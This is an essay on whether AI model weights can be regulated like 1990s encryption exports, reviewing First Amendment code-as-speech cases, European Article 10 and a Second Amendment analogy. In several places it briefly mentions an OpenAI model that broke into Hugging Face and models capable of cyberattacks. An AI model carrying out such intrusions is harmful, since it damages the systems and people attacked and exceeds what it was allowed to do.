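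It is harder to show that the harm was smaller than the benefit, because nobody has measured the harm well. A classified FBI report warned in 1992 that unregulated encryption would create an "electronic sanctuary" for crime. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), which announced the looser rules, Attorney General Janet Reno conceded that more terrorists and criminals would use encryption as a result. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and supported Clipper, told Jarvis and Martin that the bureau had not had much trouble with encryption in the 1990s. Stewart Baker, then the top lawyer at the National Security Agency (NSA), told them that the misuse his agency predicted has since occurred and will get worse.

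Neither Denning nor Baker gave figures for the losses, and police cannot easily tell what an unread message would have proved. Online banking, shopping and medical records all depend on strong encryption. These benefits were probably much larger than the losses, but encryption did hinder the police and harm some victims of crime.

The government also had other ways to get evidence. Reno and John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said in 1999 that they expected new research, including an FBI technical centre, to help investigators cope with encryption. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described NSA programmes for collecting data from internet companies and weakening commercial encryption. In 2016 the FBI reportedly got into a terrorist's iPhone by paying an outside party to exploit a flaw. Civil libertarians object to some of these methods, but the methods limited what the state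 lost when it gave up the export controls. A government that allowed the release of a dangerous model would need a comparable fallback, such as fixing vulnerable software before attackers could reach it.

### Where encryption and models differ

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It can help a criminal avoid detection, but someone still has to plan and commit the crime. A capable model can do some of that work, such as finding a flaw in a company's software and writing the code to exploit it. The contrast isn't absolute, since extortionists use encryption to lock victims' files and defenders use models to repair their own software. But the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did something PGP could not do. Calling a model that can carry out a cyberattack a weapon is less of a stretch than it was for PGP.

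AI models have far more peaceful uses than encryption. Officials in the 1990s could at least point to encryption's long military history, while most people know language models as civilian products for writing, coding and answering questions. A rule aimed at the few abilities that resemble weapons would therefore need to avoid restricting the other uses of the same weights.

Encryption code is also short enough to read, teach and print. Anyone who knew the programming language could learn how the method worked from the listing in Karn's textbook. Weights are a list of numbers that means almost nothing to a reader. At a thousand numbers to the page, Kimi K3's would fill 2.8 billion pages. Clinton's claim that the government was regulating what software does, and not what it tells people, described a textbook listing poorly. It would describe weights much better, although researchers do study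 them to learn how models work.

Encryption products were easier to make than leading AI models are. One programmer wrote PGP, and a competent company in almost any country could produce an encryption product. By June 1999 more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or distributing them, according to a George Washington University study that Kehl and colleagues cite. Few organisations can afford to train a leading AI model, so a government has fewer of them to put pressure on. This makes controls on new models more practical than controls on encryption were, but an American rule would not bind the Chinese laboratories that release most of the best open models. The small number of developers also would not help a government control weights already in circulation.

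### Why the government gave way

The lesson for AI depends on why the controls ended. EFF, which helped plaintiffs argue in court that code is speech, gives the courts much of the credit. When the administration abandoned key escrow in late 1997, judges had reached conflicting decisions and the litigation was unfinished. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House's working group on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that briefings for senior officials never treated the cases as material, but Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, called the rulings the "main driver".

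Most of the 11 insiders whom Jarvis and Martin interviewed thought industry mattered more. Microsoft and others argued that foreigners would stop buying American products and buy from someone else if the US government held the keys. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow and the European Commission rejected it, which made the warning more credible. Baker thought nobody had examined the commercial argument very closely, but said that privacy groups were far more formidable with Silicon Valley on their side. The interviewees were recalling events from decades earlier and had reputations to protect, though several came from government and had no obvious reason to flatter the software industry.

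Jarvis and Martin, however, studied the end of key escrow, and the reasons for the export decision two years later are less clear. The trade publication CIOL credited a combination of lobbying, bills in Congress and a May 1999 federal court ruling against the export rules. McCullagh (1999), in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, doubted that the bills had forced the change, because senators could have blocked them and Clinton had threatened a veto. He wondered whether the reasons included Gore's presidential ambitions and a proposal to let prosecutors use decrypted evidence without revealing how they had decrypted it. Hamre denied that the administration had given in to industry and said that the Defense Department had written the first draft, partly because its own networks needed protection.

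The court ruling may have mattered more in 1999 than the earlier ones had in 1997. It could help explain why the new rule was so lenient toward free source code, which brought in no export revenue itself but was what the plaintiffs wanted to publish. Commercial pressure more easily explains why the rule freed retail products.

A third explanation is that the controls had become impractical. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked how anyone could stop software from spreading over the internet, and noted that foreign companies were selling encryption too. But the controls still served the NSA by keeping strong encryption out of ordinary products, even if a determined minority got round them. Baker said that the NSA would happily have let hobbyists write encryption if no company with more than $10 million in annual revenue ever tried, because it expected small developers to make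 mistakes it could exploit. PGP was also too difficult for most people to use.

Industry's fear of losing sales to foreign competitors therefore seems the best explanation for the end of key escrow. The courts seem to have contributed more to the change in export rules. If court rulings alone had settled the dispute, civil libertarians could rely on the same constitutional argument today, provided that it covers model weights. A victory that depended on business support is a less secure precedent, because the software industry of the 1990s mostly wanted looser rules, while some AI companies could profit from stricter ones. The White House's retreat in July 2026, after Nvidia, Microsoft and others objected to restrictions on open models, suggests that business pressure still works when enough large companies want the same thing.

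The foreign supply of open models is also less dependable than the foreign supply of encryption was. Foreign encryption came from 500 companies in 70 countries, while the downloadable Chinese models come from a few laboratories in one country. American companies can argue, as they did about encryption, that restrictions at home would only send customers to foreign competitors. That argument would be much weaker if Beijing stopped the laboratories from publishing their best weights, a step it has reportedly considered.

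## Whether publishing model weights is protected speech

The First Amendment forbids Congress from making laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and it also binds federal agencies and the states. No appeals court has decided whether it protects someone who publishes model weights. The closest rulings concern encryption programs, a program for unlocking DVDs, and files for 3D-printing guns.

In a First Amendment case, judges first ask whether the Amendment covers the activity. If it doesn't, the government needs only a reasonable justification for restricting it. If it does, judges choose a level of scrutiny and test the restriction against it. The restriction may still survive, so a court could find that publishing model weights is covered and still let the government restrict it.

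### The encryption cases

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish it, along with a paper explaining it and the source code for a program that used it. According to EFF's *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, export law required him to submit his ideas for review, register as an arms dealer and apply for a licence. He sued in February 1995. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code was speech, which no court had done before. The same year, she ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it lacked adequate procedural safeguards. When the government moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, she struck down that department's rules too.

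In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three appeals judges agreed with the district judge. They objected to a licensing system that gave officials boundless discretion over what a scientist could publish. Their reasoning depended on the difference between readable source code and object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. Cryptographers used source code to state ideas precisely and check one another's work, much as mathematicians use equations. The majority held that source code was still protected even though a computer could also run it, but expressed no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge saw encryption source code as a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to scramble messages, even if academics sometimes shared it to show what they had built.

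This ruling is the most famous decision that code is speech, but it binds no court, not even in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion in September 1999, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The law professor Rozenshtein (2024) writes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the State Department then settled with Bernstein. But the record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* shows that Bernstein filed a new complaint that the looser rules were still too burdensome. Patel ruled for the government in July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case.

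Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs fell under its controls. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but needed a licence to export the same code electronically. A trial judge upheld the rules, finding that the code was more functional than expressive.

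The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that decision in April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Courts should consider what the code can do only when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. For that step, he called for intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them "in a direct and material way". Martin accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, but did not decide whether it did in this case. He sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had changed since its ruling.

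### The DVD case

Film studios scrambled their DVDs to prevent copying. Eric Corley posted a program that unlocked the discs, in both source and object code, and the studios sued under a 1998 copyright law that forbids trafficking in such tools. A trial judge ordered him to stop. On appeal, Judge Newman observed in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001) that the framers of the First Amendment were no more thinking about computers than about radio or films.

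Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, explains that for the Second Circuit, whether the First Amendment covers code depended on whom the programmer was addressing. In the court's view, the First Amendment never covers a programmer's commands to a computer. It may cover what a program communicates to an ordinary user, but only if the program engages the user's mind, and clicking to run it is not enough. The court presumed that the First Amendment covers code one programmer passes to another, even object code, because a trained person can get information from it.

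The First Amendment therefore covered Corley's program, but he still lost. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the order, reasoning that the copyright law applied to the program only because it could make a computer unlock a disc. A developer who cites this case to show that open weights are covered also has to explain how a rule against models that can break into computers differs from the law upheld there.

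### The Third Circuit's test

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company unless it stopped supplying them to the state's residents. That November the state made it a crime to give unlicensed people in New Jersey digital instructions that could program a printer to make a gun. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the law mainly on free-speech grounds, arguing in the trial court that all computer code is speech.

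The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, rejected that argument on 12 February 2026. Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but that judges cannot assume it does because code is inherently functional. Whoever claims protection must show that the particular use of the code expresses or communicates ideas. Purely functional code, with no expressive purpose or use, falls outside. Judges are to consider:

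- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code
- how its writer or user interacts with it
- who is communicating through it, and to whom
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what, if anything, it communicates

Krause found the comparison with sheet music unconvincing, because a score has no purely functional use, while code can do things that express nothing. She also argued that something isn't speech just because people can learn from it, borrowing law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob one. If all code were automatically protected, viruses and ransomware would be too. She thought code was closer to aeronautical charts, which another appeals court had treated as technical products, more like a compass than a book.

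The court left open whether files for printing guns are speech. It upheld the dismissal because the company had not explained what its files were, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add those details, but the company declined. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code. That seems too optimistic, since Martin had asked for much less evidence.

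The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by its lawyers Blackman and Flores (2026), argues that the appeals courts now disagree about when a judge should consider what code does. The Sixth Circuit does so after finding that the First Amendment covers the code, when it tests the government's reasons for the restriction. The Third Circuit does so before finding coverage, so a publisher can lose without the government having to justify anything. The petition adds that a federal judge in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's test two weeks later and denied temporary relief in another case for lack of facts. The disagreement is real but less clear-cut than the petition suggests, because Junger's programs in the Sixth Circuit case were source code, and it is unclear whether the gun-design files in the Third Circuit case are.

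The petition, No. 26-184, was still undecided on 2 December 2026. According to the Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), New Jersey first waived its right to respond. The Court requested a response anyway on 24 September, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The state filed its opposition on 25 November. The petitioners also ask whether the case should have gone back to Texas, so the justices could take it and decide only that question.

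### The case for protection

Weights are neither source code nor object code, so none of these rulings settles whether publishing them is protected. The several arguments that it is protected differ in whose speech they concern.

The most traditional argument is that weights are scientific communication. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, and Mozilla led a joint comment to the Commerce Department's study of open weights. As Rozenshtein quotes it, the comment warned that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". A paper describing a model reports what its authors think they found. With the weights, other researchers can repeat the tests, look for flaws the authors missed and try changes of their own. The Bernstein majority relied on similar uses of source code, including peer review.

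In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, the lawyer Paradis (2024) makes the more ambitious claim that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny. He separates the program that runs a model, which is a set of instructions, from the weights, which are data representing patterns in an enormous body of human writing. People chose that writing and decided how much each part should count, so he compares them to editors. A model trained only on transcripts from Fox News would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC's, and the Chinese government cares enough about such choices to audit training data. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech is itself expression, even when algorithms do the sorting.

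Developers continue to make editorial choices after a model has processed its training data. They also decide what it should refuse and what tone it should take, as Barthold (2026) points out in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom. On this reasoning, a developer who publishes weights is publishing the result of all those decisions.

Barthold's main argument, however, rests on the right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has long recognised. In 1965 the Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Four years later it ruled that a man could keep obscene films in his own home. Barthold infers that Americans have a right to read AI models' output, whether or not a machine can be a speaker.

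His paper is about a model's answers, so applying it to weights takes an extra step. For part of that step, he uses a 1959 case about a Los Angeles bookseller convicted of stocking an obscene book. The Court threw out the conviction because holding booksellers responsible for every book they stocked would lead them to stock fewer, leaving the public less to read. A rule against distributing weights could similarly deprive readers of a model's answers. But unlike a Chinese magazine, which could only persuade its reader, a model can also act on a computer, and the old cases give no guidance on how to handle that.

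People also use models to speak. Preston Byrne, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, argues that a chatbot's user is both speaker and listener, because the model continues a conversation that the user began. Dean Ball, a policy writer also quoted by Zvi, wants advocates to move beyond the slogan that code is speech. He suggests finding the facts that best show that creating, distributing and using advanced AI is expression, and asks who outside the AI labs could sue. A good plaintiff might be a novelist who has fine-tuned a model on her own drafts, or a newspaper that uses one to search confidential documents. Ball expects national security to make such cases difficult.

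This argument from use seems the strongest of the group because it doesn't require finding meaning in a list of numbers. Rozenshtein accepts part of it. He writes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though the game's object code is not itself protected, and that limits on sharing weights might likewise violate users' rights if they stopped people from using a model.

### The case against

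Rozenshtein denies that publishing weights is generally speech. He observes that anyone with a basic knowledge of Python can follow the source code for a small model, but even an expert cannot see what its weights mean. Programmers exchange source code partly to explain ideas to each other, whereas people exchange weights so that a computer can run the model. He admits that there is no sharp line between speech and function, but considers weights clearly functional.

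He supports this with a thought experiment that Kerr devised to criticise the Junger decision. Suppose you have designed a new padlock and want to explain to someone how it works. You could write a description, but they would learn more if you gave them the lock to take apart. The lock is therefore an excellent way to communicate ideas about itself. The same is true of every object and every act, so if that were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would cover everything. By this reasoning, researchers may learn a great deal from a set of weights, but that alone does not make the developer's release of them speech.

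Trevino and Nikolich reach a similar conclusion in *Securing the Weights*, a conference paper from April 2026. They argue that weights are mainly functional and that people do not use them to communicate, so distributing them is conduct. They treat a model's answers separately, in line with scholars who would protect those answers through listeners' rights. Someone could therefore agree with much of Barthold's paper and still think that the government may control the weights.

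A person without the weights may not be able to get the answers, which makes it hard to treat the two separately. Rozenshtein replies that most people use closed models or reach models through the cloud, so they don't need their own copy. That reply was stronger in 2024 than it is now. In June 2026 a government letter led Anthropic to switch off Fable for everyone, and a novelist whose closed model refuses to write a violent scene can't remove the refusal. The availability of other models still matters when a court decides how heavily a restriction burdens speech, but it is a weaker reason for saying that no speech is involved.

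A different objection to the editorial argument comes from Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, who say in a passage quoted by Paradis that weights are almost never any human's expression, since a machine produces them and no human can read them. Paradis replies that the pits on a compact disc and the pulses in an optical fibre are unreadable too, yet nobody doubts that they carry speech. The comparison is imperfect because a disc player returns the song that a musician recorded, while a model produces sentences that nobody chose and can argue either side of most questions. Paradis concedes this difference but says that the Supreme Court has never required expression to convey a definite idea, and gives instrumental music as an example.

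The Court may be less settled on this than he suggests. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice at all when a platform leaves it to a language model to decide which posts are hateful. A federal judge in Florida relied on that question in 2025 when she declined to dismiss a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The company had sought dismissal on First Amendment grounds, arguing that its chatbot's words were speech. Barthold thinks the judge was wrong, because the Court has protected parade organisers who let in almost anyone and did not edit the marchers' messages. The parties later settled.

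Editorial choice is a good argument against a law that dictates which opinions a model may express or which books it may be trained on, but a weaker one against a law that applies because a model can break into a bank's computers. The developer's choices helped produce that ability, but the government would be regulating it regardless of what the developer meant to express.

Zvi makes a more practical objection. He predicts that if judges stopped the government from controlling how people use a model, the government would try to keep developers from training it or people from obtaining it. Weights could still be speech, but a court ruling that protects publishing them could lead to controls at an earlier stage, where fewer people would notice them.

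### Reading meaning from weights

Rozenshtein's argument relies partly on the claim that people cannot understand weights. Interpretability researchers try to understand them by working out how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour. They might feed a model thousands of texts, find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever the subject is a certain city, and then strengthen or suppress the pattern to see how the answers change. Salib and his co-authors acknowledge that these researchers had begun to interpret a medium-sized model, but say the work took months and a great deal of computing power.

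This weakens the factual claim, and will weaken it more as the methods improve. Rozenshtein's wording allows for this, since he says only that nobody can understand a model without running it or using sophisticated analysis, and much interpretability work involves both. But the difficulty of understanding something is a poor test of whether it is speech, since an ancient inscription is still writing while scholars struggle to decipher it.

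Rozenshtein's better argument is that people mainly use weights to run a model, and interpretability research affects that argument less. People can learn from things nobody wrote, as a geologist learns a valley's history from its rocks. Most of what interpretability researchers learn from a model is also about the model itself, just as examining Kerr's padlock teaches someone about the padlock. A supporter of protection can answer that weights also hold information about the world, such as grammar and history, and so resemble a scientific dataset. Rozenshtein considers this comparison and rejects it because people don't mainly use weights to look things up in the numbers.

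Under the Third Circuit's test, however, the particular use matters. A laboratory that publishes a small model so that other scientists can examine its workings could say who will study the weights, how, and what they expect to learn, which are the details Defense Distributed left out. A company that releases a model for customers to build into their products would find it much harder to provide those details. Interpretability therefore gives some publishers a decent claim to coverage without establishing that all weights are speech.

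### A permit rule in court

Suppose Congress passes a law requiring a permit to publish any model that scores above a set level on a government test of hacking ability. The Commerce Department may refuse a permit if it believes publication would endanger national security, and it has no deadline for deciding. A university laboratory wants to publish such a model for interpretability research, a company wants to release another for general use, and both sue.

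The laboratory and the company must first show that the First Amendment covers publishing their weights. Under the views of Rozenshtein and of Trevino and Nikolich, they would ordinarily fail, and the court would apply only rational-basis review, which a rule meant to prevent cyberattacks would almost certainly pass. Under the Third Circuit's test, the laboratory might succeed and the company fail, depending on the evidence each produced. Martin's reasoning would cover both, but a judge would first have to extend it from source code to weights. Under Paradis's view, both would automatically be covered. A novelist who wanted to run the company's model at home could also sue as a reader and speaker, and her claim might survive even if the company's failed.

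If the First Amendment applies, the judge next asks whether the rule targets a message. Paradis would say that the rule burdens the creation and distribution of pure speech and so requires strict scrutiny. The DVD case supports the opposite conclusion, since the permit depends on what a model can make computers do, regardless of the views it expresses. The answer could change if the test measured whether a model can explain how to make a dangerous virus, because that test would examine information the model gives people in words, which looks much more like content. Lawmakers who want to avoid strict scrutiny therefore have a reason to limit the test to hacking.

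The permit requirement is the weakest part of this law. If the First Amendment covers weights, the requirement is a prior restraint with the faults the Ninth Circuit panel found in the encryption rules, since officials can refuse permits for vague reasons and take as long as they like. *Is Code Protected Speech?*, a law-journal article about the gun files, says such licensing schemes are unconstitutional under long-standing doctrine. A judge could strike down the law on this ground without deciding how dangerous the models are. Corley's case would not support the requirement, because a judge issued the order against him after a trial, under a law that banned such tools outright and did not let officials decide who could publish them.

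Congress could fix some of these problems by defining the grounds for refusal, giving the department 30 days to decide, and requiring it to go to court and prove its case before blocking a release. The law would then resemble the film-licensing systems that the Supreme Court has tolerated. But a refusal would still prevent publication altogether, and a judge might demand proof of the immediate and irreparable harm that Justice Stewart looked for in the Pentagon Papers case.

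The repaired law would still face the level of scrutiny the judge had chosen. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government could show that the danger is real by pointing to AISI's tests and to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. It would have more trouble showing that the law reduces it. In December 2026 the best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese ones, so a permit system that binds only American developers might block models less capable than those anyone can already download. The laboratory could also argue that the law burdens more speech than necessary because it has no exception for research. The government would reply that an exception is useless once the weights are public, since criminals can download them too, and would offer researchers supervised access instead.

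A court applying strict scrutiny would probably strike down the law. The challengers could propose milder measures, such as mandatory testing with notice to the government, or a delay before release during which defenders use the model to repair their software. The government would have to explain why none of these would be sufficient. Paradis notes that national-security laws have occasionally survived strict scrutiny, so very strong evidence about a particular model might be enough to uphold the law.

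Under existing precedent, a court that finds that the First Amendment covers weights seems more likely to apply intermediate scrutiny than strict scrutiny to a rule about hacking. It would probably reject the first version of this law as a prior restraint. The repaired version could be upheld or struck down, and the result would depend more on the evidence of danger than on whether weights are speech.

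### The European Convention on Human Rights

Whether model weights count as speech would probably matter less in Europe. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries including the United Kingdom, protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. It also allows restrictions that are prescribed by law and necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as national security and preventing crime. *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023), an essay from the European think tank Open Future, argues that AI models communicate ideas and that Article 10 protects the freedom to share research results. Any restriction on open models would then have to be proportionate to its aim. The essay called precautionary restrictions disproportionate on the grounds that the most extreme risks were speculative. A government defending a rule about hacking could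 now offer much better evidence than in 2023. The European Court of Human Rights does not appear to have ruled on model weights. It examines prior restraints closely but does not forbid them, and it gives governments some latitude on national security, so a narrow permit system might have a better chance there than in the United States.

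## The comparison with the right to bear arms

Some defenders of open weights think free speech is the wrong right to rely on, because a model that can break into a bank's computers is awkward to defend as speech. The Second Amendment already protects weapons, which everyone agrees are dangerous. It forbids the government to infringe "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this right belongs to individuals, whether or not they serve in a militia.

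People who compare AI to guns may be making any of three claims. The legal claim is that an AI model is an arm, so judges must strike down some restrictions on it. The claim by analogy is that citizens should have powerful AI for the same reasons they should have guns, whatever the courts decide. The political claim is that the gun-rights movement has shown how to defend a technology.

### Two essays

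*OSD 384*, a 2026 newsletter headed "AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment", makes both the analogy and the political claim. Its publisher, Open Source Defense, is a gun-rights group that also invests in start-ups, and released it soon after Anthropic restored access to Fable. The essay accepts that AI is dangerous, but argues that dangerous technology should be decentralised because its good uses will solve the problems its bad uses cause. It also argues that gun rights are winning because their supporters have embraced this idea. It does not make the legal claim. It calls free speech the only mainstream framework for a technical legal argument against government control, but argues that the Second Amendment fits better as technology grows more dangerous.

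The essay's main evidence is the internet, which governments barely regulated and which has brought enormous benefits. This supports light regulation of useful technology in general, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that the essay treats as unusually dangerous.

In *The Right to Bear Technology*, Katherine Boyle (2025), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a looser version of the analogy. She observes that the Second Amendment is the only amendment that explicitly grants Americans a right to a specific technology. She infers from this that Americans have a heritage of using technology freely, for expression and, if necessary, for force. She concedes that the Constitution does not directly codify such a right and that most technology has no specific protection. Her firm invests in technology companies and would benefit if the public shared her view.

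Boyle's observation could equally support the opposite conclusion, since people who protected one technology by name may not have meant to protect others. Her history also fits poorly with the idea of arming citizens against the state. She describes how Silicon Valley grew by supplying the state, noting that the Defense Department bought 72% of all integrated circuits in 1965, and she urges technology companies to serve the national interest again.

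### Whether an AI model is an arm

The legal claim would have to pass several tests, beginning with the meaning of "arms". In *Heller* the Court relied on eighteenth-century dictionaries, one of which defined arms as "weapons of offence, or armour of defence". The Second Amendment covers arms that a person can carry, including kinds that did not exist in 1791, so the novelty of AI is no obstacle. In *Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016), the Court threw out a state ruling that had upheld a ban on stun guns partly because they were a modern invention.

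A model's purpose is a bigger problem for the comparison. People mostly use language models to write, code and answer questions, and a tool does not become an arm just because someone could do harm with it. A model that is good at hacking comes closer to being one. But the Supreme Court understood bearing arms as carrying them in case of a confrontation, and the law lets people shoot an attacker in self-defence. US computer-crime law has no similar exception for breaking into an attacker's computer. The main lawful way to defend yourself with such a model is to find and fix flaws in your own software, which is more like wearing armour than firing a gun.

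The best candidate for an AI "arm" would be software built into a weapon, such as a model that steers an armed drone. White's *From Muskets to Machine Guns?*, a law student's article arguing for a broad right to bear arms, includes a weapon's necessary parts and accessories in its definition of "arms". Some appeals courts have distinguished arms from accessories in cases about ammunition magazines. Even under White's definition, protection for the drone's software would not extend to a general-purpose model that someone could adapt to steer a drone.

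The government once listed encryption as a munition, but this would add little to a Second Amendment argument for model weights. The list served export policy, whereas the Court in *Heller* interpreted "arms" by what the word meant to the people who adopted the Amendment. Even Defense Distributed has relied mainly on free speech to defend its gun files.

If a judge nevertheless accepted that a model was an arm, the next question would be whether it was in common use. This test comes from a 1939 case about a sawn-off shotgun, which the Supreme Court read in *Heller* as denying protection to weapons that law-abiding citizens do not typically own for lawful purposes. The answer would depend on how broadly the judge described the weapon. Language models as a class are plainly in common use, but models that can carry out a serious cyberattack are much newer, and few people own a computer that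 could run Kimi K3.

The common-use test is also circular, as White points out. It doesn't protect a new weapon until many people have it, yet it lets the government prevent them from getting it. This is a serious problem for open weights because nobody outside the laboratory uses a model before its release. The test might therefore protect a model that millions have already downloaded but not stop the government from requiring a permit to publish the next one.

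In *Heller*, the Supreme Court also said that governments could traditionally forbid people to carry "dangerous and unusual weapons". Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately in *Caetano* that a government may ban a weapon only if it is both dangerous and unusual. If a majority adopted his reading, the government could not ban a popular arm however much damage it did. It could still ban a rare model with exceptional hacking ability, because that model would be both dangerous and unusual.

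The last test is the historical one set by *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022). Once the Second Amendment's text covers what someone is doing, the government must show that its rule fits the nation's tradition of regulating firearms. Judges no longer weigh the rule's benefits against its burden on the right, as they did under intermediate scrutiny. A court applying *Bruen* strictly would find very few old laws resembling a permit to publish software.

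But *United States v. Rahimi* (2024) made the historical test easier for governments to pass. The Court voted 8–1 to uphold a law disarming people under certain domestic-violence restraining orders, although no early law had done exactly the same. It relied on the principle behind two kinds of old law, one requiring dangerous people to post a bond and the other punishing those who terrorised the public with weapons. To restrict AI models, a government could similarly look to old laws for a principle that allows it to control tools that threaten many people at once. But *Rahimi* concerned dangerous individuals, so it better supports keeping a model from a convicted hacker than keeping it from everyone.

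Under current law, model weights probably do not count as "arms", so the Second Amendment claim would fail. Even if they did, the amendment protects keeping and bearing arms, whereas a rule against releasing weights restricts the supplier. Gun owners can argue that a right to have something implies some right to obtain it, but in *Heller* the Supreme Court described laws restricting commercial sales as presumptively lawful.

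### The rifle case in the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court may soon change some of these tests. On 30 June 2026 it agreed to decide in *Viramontes v. Cook County, IL* (2026) whether Americans have a constitutional right to own AR-15s and similar semi-automatic rifles. The case challenges a ban in Cook County, Illinois, and the Court joined it with a challenge to Connecticut's ban. Appeals courts had sided with both governments. The Seventh Circuit treated AR-15s as similar to military rifles, which it said the Second Amendment does not protect. Gooding (2026) explains in *Amy Coney Barrett confronts gun rights lawyer on 'social problem' of AR-15s* that the Second Circuit found a tradition of regulating new weapons particularly suited to criminal violence.

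The Cook County case is now called *Khaya v. Cook County*, because Cutberto Viramontes asked to leave it in October. *The Supreme Court Heard the AR-15 Case* (Cruise, 2026) reports that the county argued the case was moot because the remaining challenger, Christopher Khaya, wanted a different rifle. The challengers replied that he also wanted an AR-15. The justices put off the mootness question until after oral argument. It does not affect the Connecticut case, so they can reach the main issue either way.

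The Court heard both cases on 2 December. Peter Patterson, for the challengers, said that the rifles were in common use for lawful purposes, and the Trump administration supported him. Chief Justice John Roberts asked whether a state could ban a rifle before it became popular. Patterson said it could not, because an arm did not have to earn common-use status. Roberts replied that in that case the term "doesn't seem to make much sense", as quoted in Balls and Strikes' *The Conservative Justices Think Lawmakers Should Be Powerless to Stop School Shootings* (2026), an article hostile to the challengers.

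Justice Amy Coney Barrett told Patterson that his position left legislatures few ways to respond to mass shootings, then told the bans' lawyer that the reasons for calling AR-15s too dangerous seemed to apply equally to the handguns protected by *Heller*. Justice Elena Kagan found it "inconceivable" that no state could ban a technology because of its "super dangerous qualities".

Reporters disagreed about how the Supreme Court was likely to rule on AR-15 bans. An early ABC News story, *Supreme Court appears likely to strike bans on AR-15 assault-style guns* (2026), predicted a win for the challengers, while CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026) described a closely divided Court. Bragg (2026), in *Supreme Court asks*, expects Roberts and Barrett to decide the outcome and the Court to rule by summer 2027.

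The Court is unlikely to classify AI models as arms, but its reasoning could affect arguments by analogy. A narrow ruling that AR-15s are too popular to ban would help only technologies that people already own in large numbers. If the Court accepted Patterson's answer to Roberts, a new weapon would be protected from its first day on sale, which is what supporters of open weights would want for a new model. If it upheld the bans because governments have long controlled new and especially dangerous weapons, safety advocates would gain a constitutional precedent for acting early when something is new and dangerous. Law professor Darrell Miller, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *Darrell Miller Discusses Supreme Court Review of Cook County Assault Weapons Ban*, says that opinions applying *Bruen* always have consequences beyond the regulation at issue.

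### What gun law allows

Even if the legal claim succeeded completely, it would leave room for a great deal of regulation. In *Heller*, the Supreme Court listed types of rule it presumed lawful, including bans on gun ownership by felons and on guns in schools and government buildings. Federal law requires commercial gun dealers to have a licence and to run background checks on buyers. Congress restricted machine guns in 1934 and 1968, and in 1986 it banned civilians from owning any that were not already registered.

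In *Will the Supreme Court Really Announce a Right to Possess Assault Rifles?*, Dorf (2026) recounts Barrett's suggestion at the December argument that states might "regulate the heck out of" AR-15s even if they could not ban them. Kagan offered a similar compromise, allowing heavy regulation short of a complete ban. Patterson himself accepted that some laws restricting violent felons, or letting courts take guns from people who pose a threat, could be constitutional.

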